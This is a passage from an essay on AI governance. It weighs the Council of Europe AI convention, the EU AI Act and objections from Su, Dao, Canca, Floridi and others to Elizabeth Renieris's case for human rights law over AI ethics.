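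The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI (Council of Europe, 2024). It requires states to ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions in which AI played a substantial part, and can complain to an authority. SyRI gave people too little of this information. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can choose to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and states need not apply it to national security. The parties must report to one another on what they have done, but the treaty creates no court.

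The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists no other ratifications as of its latest entry, from June 2026. Twenty states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have signed without ratifying. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. On that record, the convention is not yet in force and does not yet bind anyone as a treaty.

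States have already made different choices about how to cover companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would cover companies mainly through its own AI Act, which has most of the practical force.

The AI Act binds companies, including foreign ones that sell AI in the EU. A company that uses AI in a prohibited way faces fines of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems, including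 many used to decide on welfare benefits. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027.

In the 2023 podcast, when the Act was still a draft, Renieris called Europe's efforts laudable. But she feared that legislators were repeating the mistakes of data protection by writing rules for one technology, and would soon need another law for quantum computing. She had some grounds for this, since the Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. However, the existing human rights treaties do not give any regulator the power to inspect a company's model or take it off the market, so Europe had to write a law about AI to create that power.

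## Objections from defenders of ethics and critics of human rights

The legal scholars Anna Su and André Dao have reviewed *Beyond Data*, and both object more to Renieris's proposed solution than to her account of the problem. Several other writers have defended ethics against arguments like hers, though not in reply to her.

### Anna Su on practice and ownership

Su, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thinks human rights law has a place in governing AI. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) saw the law's definitions as its biggest advantage over corporate ethics codes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has listed 21 definitions of fairness, whereas courts and campaigners have narrowed what equality can mean in law through decades of argument. Su also hoped that shared rights would make it harder for companies to seek out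 the country with the weakest rules.

In *New Technologies and the Return to Human Rights*, her 2023 review of the book, Su agrees with Renieris that protecting data is different from protecting people. But she finds the book "light on details" about how human rights would work in practice. She thinks it uncontroversial that human rights treaties apply to AI, as contract and competition law do. The difficulty is saying what a general right requires of a particular system.

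Su cites Philip Alston's 2019 report on automated welfare systems as an example of the detailed work she wants. Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, also sent a brief to the Dutch court in the SyRI case, where the judges had to apply a general right to a particular system.

Renieris partly answers this objection by proposing compulsory audits, safety standards and bans on certain technologies. But these are only broad kinds of rules, and a hospital would learn little from them about whether its software violated the right to health. Yeung and Jones supply some of the missing detail in their own designs.

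Su's closing questions are harder for Renieris to answer. Su asks who should own and control technology companies, and whether rights centred on individual autonomy can deal with inequalities built into the digital economy. In her 2022 article, she had illustrated the problem with the case of Ed Bridges, who sued South Wales Police for scanning his face in public. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020, but a claim about one man's privacy could not address the surveillance economy that makes the technology so common. She also cited research showing that lawsuits over social rights in poorer countries have tended to help the middle and upper classes more than the poor.

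Renieris says more about control than about ownership. She has questioned the share structures of some Silicon Valley companies and called for closer scrutiny of mergers. Reform in either area could limit concentrated power without changing who profits. She also wants policymakers to take economic and social rights seriously, which partly answers the charge of individualism. However, she does not explain how those rights would apply to a company.

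Su sees a Canadian case as a hopeful sign that human rights law can address more than individual rights. In 2021, federal and provincial privacy authorities found that Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, had subjected Canadians to mass surveillance. But the case is awkward for both Su and Renieris, because the authorities were applying statutes on personal information rather than human rights law, and Renieris thinks such statutes are too narrow to capture these harms.

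Su also points out that human rights law was designed to restrain states. Shany (2025), in *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, examines three attempts to extend it to large technology companies and finds structural obstacles. One is that some proposed digital rights, such as a right to have a human make a decision, have no close offline equivalent, so states and companies have little experience to draw on when applying them.

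### André Dao on the history of human rights

Renieris calls for going back to the original understanding of privacy and data protection as human rights. Dao (2024), a research fellow at Melbourne Law School, calls the past she wants to return to "a nostalgic fantasy". In *A Historiography of Amnesia*, he treats her call as a symptom of a wider tendency in writing about technology to present human rights as moral ground that nobody disputes.

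According to Dao, such writing leaves out decades of critical scholarship. That scholarship describes human rights as the product of particular times and political struggles. It also connects them with neoliberalism (the policy of leaving as much as possible to markets), rule by experts and the habit of turning social life into data.

History supports the claim that human rights were never above politics. Eight states abstained when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. Business was also involved in the UN from the beginning. In his research on IBM, Dao notes that the only private-sector organisation accredited at the negotiations over the UN Charter was the International Chamber of Commerce, whose president before the war had been Thomas J. Watson of IBM. None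 of this makes the rights unsound, and many countries wrote similar rights into their constitutions when they became independent.

In *Human Rights for the Data Society*, a book due out on 31 December, Dao (2026) argues that the UN adopted digital data technologies for its human rights work in the 2010s, and so helped to make the largest technology companies seem indispensable to it. If he is right, some of the institutions that Renieris would rely on to restrain these companies have come to depend on them.

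Renieris can answer part of this objection. Her book describes how companies remade the right to privacy to suit themselves, so she does not ignore corporate influence. Her proposal also doesn't depend on human rights having an innocent history, since the court in The Hague could set aside the SyRI law regardless of what happened in 1948. But she does not explain what would stop companies from remaking other human rights in the same way.

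### Impact assessments in Myanmar and Eritrea

Su and Dao both discuss Facebook's conduct in Myanmar. In 2018 UN investigators concluded that the platform had played a "determining role" in stirring up hatred of the Rohingya minority. Facebook hired BSR, a corporate responsibility consultancy, to do a human rights impact assessment. The company then admitted it needed to do more and promised to follow BSR's recommendations. The Lauterpacht Centre for International Law (2026), announcing a discussion of a chapter from Dao's book, wrote that statements inciting violence were reportedly still common on Facebook in Myanmar years later.

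Su reports that the assessment cleared Facebook of causing or contributing to human rights harm. The researchers Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal found that the assessment had not adequately examined the most important effects of Facebook's presence. They still saw value in such assessments and recommended that future ones cover technical and social factors.

Dao doesn't think better expertise would have solved the problem. He describes the result as "organised irresponsibility", in which a company may continue or even expand a harmful business as long as it keeps assessing itself. His criticism applies directly to the UN Guiding Principles, the main human rights standard for business, which call for this kind of self-examination.

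Su also cites a mine in Eritrea whose Canadian owner, Nevsun Resources, had a human rights policy that incorporated the Guiding Principles. In 2015 an outside assessor judged the risk of child labour there to be remote. Meanwhile, Eritrean workers were suing Nevsun in Canada over alleged forced labour and torture. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada let the case go ahead. It left open whether a company can be liable under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding, so there may be an exception to the general rule that human rights law binds only states. Nevsun settled before any court decided whether the allegations were true.

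These cases count against Renieris's 2021 proposal for "process-oriented" regulation, because a company can complete a required audit and carry on as before. They count less against Yeung's design, in which a regulator could reject a company's assessment. Nobody had that power over the report on Myanmar, so the case cannot show whether Dao is right about assessments in general or only about those companies commission themselves.

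### Moral reasoning and conflicts between rights

Cansu Canca, a philosopher who founded the AI Ethics Lab, argues that human rights cannot replace ethics. *AI & Global Governance* (Canca, 2019), an essay for the United Nations University, responded to a Harvard report that used the Universal Declaration to examine AI.

Her example is AI that diagnoses disease. Better diagnosis serves several rights, including the right to life, but developers need patients' data, which affects the right to privacy. A technical method that fully protected privacy would remove the conflict, and the Declaration and the main ethical theories would all support using it. But if developers cannot find one, and patients are dying in the meantime, the Declaration does not specify which right should take priority.

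Canca thinks ethical theory can take the question further. A utilitarian would look for the option that does the least harm overall. A follower of Kant would ask what privacy means when names have been removed from the data but a skilled person could still identify the patients. A theorist of justice would look at how each choice affects different groups.

This argument works against the Declaration on its own, but human rights law also has courts, which use the proportionality test when rights and public aims conflict. The test gives judges a sequence of questions, but they still have to decide how much privacy it is reasonable to give up to catch fraud. That is partly a moral judgement, so Canca is right that moral reasoning is unavoidable. But it matters who does the reasoning. Canca accepts that ethics may leave more than one justifiable option, and a company that reasons for itself can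 pick the one that suits it. A court has to give its reasons in public, and the losing side can usually appeal.

Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, defends ethics more broadly in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She agrees that companies have used the language of ethics to avoid regulation, but she thinks their critics have started to treat ethics as nothing more than advisory boards and publicity. She sees moral philosophy as a way to work out which policies are justified, one that people can use to argue against self-regulation.

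This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Renieris, because she objects to lists of principles and has defended technology ethics as a practice. Her own case for human rights starts from a moral judgement that Zuckerberg's Harvard website involved an indignity the law had missed.

Harcourt thinks critics of AI overlook their own faults. He compares blaming AI to scapegoating, in which a community symbolically loads its faults onto an animal and comes away feeling pure. He once saw a sign on a railway station cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that a species that already treated its own members like machines should not be surprised that it has built machines that ask people how they feel. He also criticizes consumers, and thinks that blaming only greedy producers would be another way of flattering ourselves.

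Renieris's history of washing machines fits Harcourt's view, since people's own rising standards were part of the problem. But even if we all share responsibility for what we demand from technology, we still have to decide whose conduct the law should restrict. Neither the people SyRI flagged nor the customers Rite Aid's staff followed around its shops had asked for the technology.

### Ethics offices with and without power

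Many technology companies have set up offices to apply their ethical principles, and defenders of ethics need a way to tell the serious ones from the symbolic ones. One test comes from strategic contingency theory, an account of power inside organisations that David Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. In this theory, a department has power if it meets three conditions:

- It deals with uncertainty that affects other departments.
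- Nobody else could easily do its work.
- The organisation's main business would quickly suffer without it.

Google's ATEAC, whose unpaid members were to meet four times a year, would have failed the last condition because product teams could have kept working without it.

An investigator can gauge an ethics office's power by checking whether projects need its approval, whether it has ever refused it, and whether engineers follow its instructions. Budget and staff numbers matter too, because an office with a veto may still be too small to examine most of what a large company builds. Some offices may have power and use it badly, for example by waiving reviews near a deadline or helping to hide misconduct. An office without power might still prompt a researcher to think again, but the public could not rely on that.

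Most of this evidence is inside the company. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Renieris's argument about audits also applies here, because a company has little incentive to reveal that its ethics office is weak.

Binding law can strengthen a company's ethics office. If the company risks a large fine for releasing an unlawful system, its managers have a reason to listen to the staff who can recognise one. Pressure from customers, investors or employees can have the same effect, but is harder to sustain. This role for law fits Renieris's view in 2021 that companies need both ethics and law.

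### Floridi on soft law that leads to binding rules

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, has belonged to several of the bodies that critics accuse of ethics washing, including ATEAC and the European Commission's expert group, where he sat with Metzinger. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), he distinguishes "iterative" soft law, which moves towards binding rules, from "substitutive" soft law, which replaces them.

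His main example of the iterative kind is data protection, where decades of non-binding frameworks shaped the GDPR. He also says that the EU's AI Act drew on the expert group's work and on AI4People, an earlier project that he led himself. To recognise iterative soft law while governments are still drafting it, he suggests looking for four features:

- a date for review or expiry;
- a stated plan for a binding instrument, with a timetable;
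- specific responsibilities for identifiable bodies;
- some duty to monitor or report.

By this test, Floridi judges UNESCO's Recommendation and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi to be substitutive. He makes a partial exception for the OECD's principles, because the OECD has a peer review system and EU legislators referred to the principles when they wrote the AI Act. He is too hard on UNESCO when he says it created no monitoring mechanism, since the Recommendation has a section on monitoring and evaluation, though the Recommendation sets no timetable for a treaty.

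Floridi thinks each declaration without consequences makes the next one less credible. Companies take part because it requires nothing of them, and politicians can report progress without having changed anything. Renieris's complaint that a decade of principles gave industry time describes soft law that substitutes for binding law well, but it is less fair to the texts that legislators later used.

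Some binding treaties have also had disappointing results. Floridi cites a 2002 study by Oona Hathaway, which he acknowledges is contested. She found that ratifying a human rights treaty was sometimes associated with a worse record on human rights, and suggested this was because governments gained approval by ratifying and faced little enforcement at home. The political scientist Beth Simmons was more favourable in 2009, finding that treaties did improve conduct where people could go to court or organise to demand their rights. On either account, a treaty's effect depends on what people can do with it in their own country. Renieris's proposal would therefore do more for people in the Netherlands than for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, who, as Su notes, have no clear legal remedy against the companies that supply facial recognition to the police.

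Floridi says that he would be wrong if repeated declarations had made binding agreements more likely. The 2024 Seoul summit is a possible counterexample, though it led to no international agreement. Leading AI developers promised there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. The law makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but each company still writes its own framework and so decides much of what it has to do.
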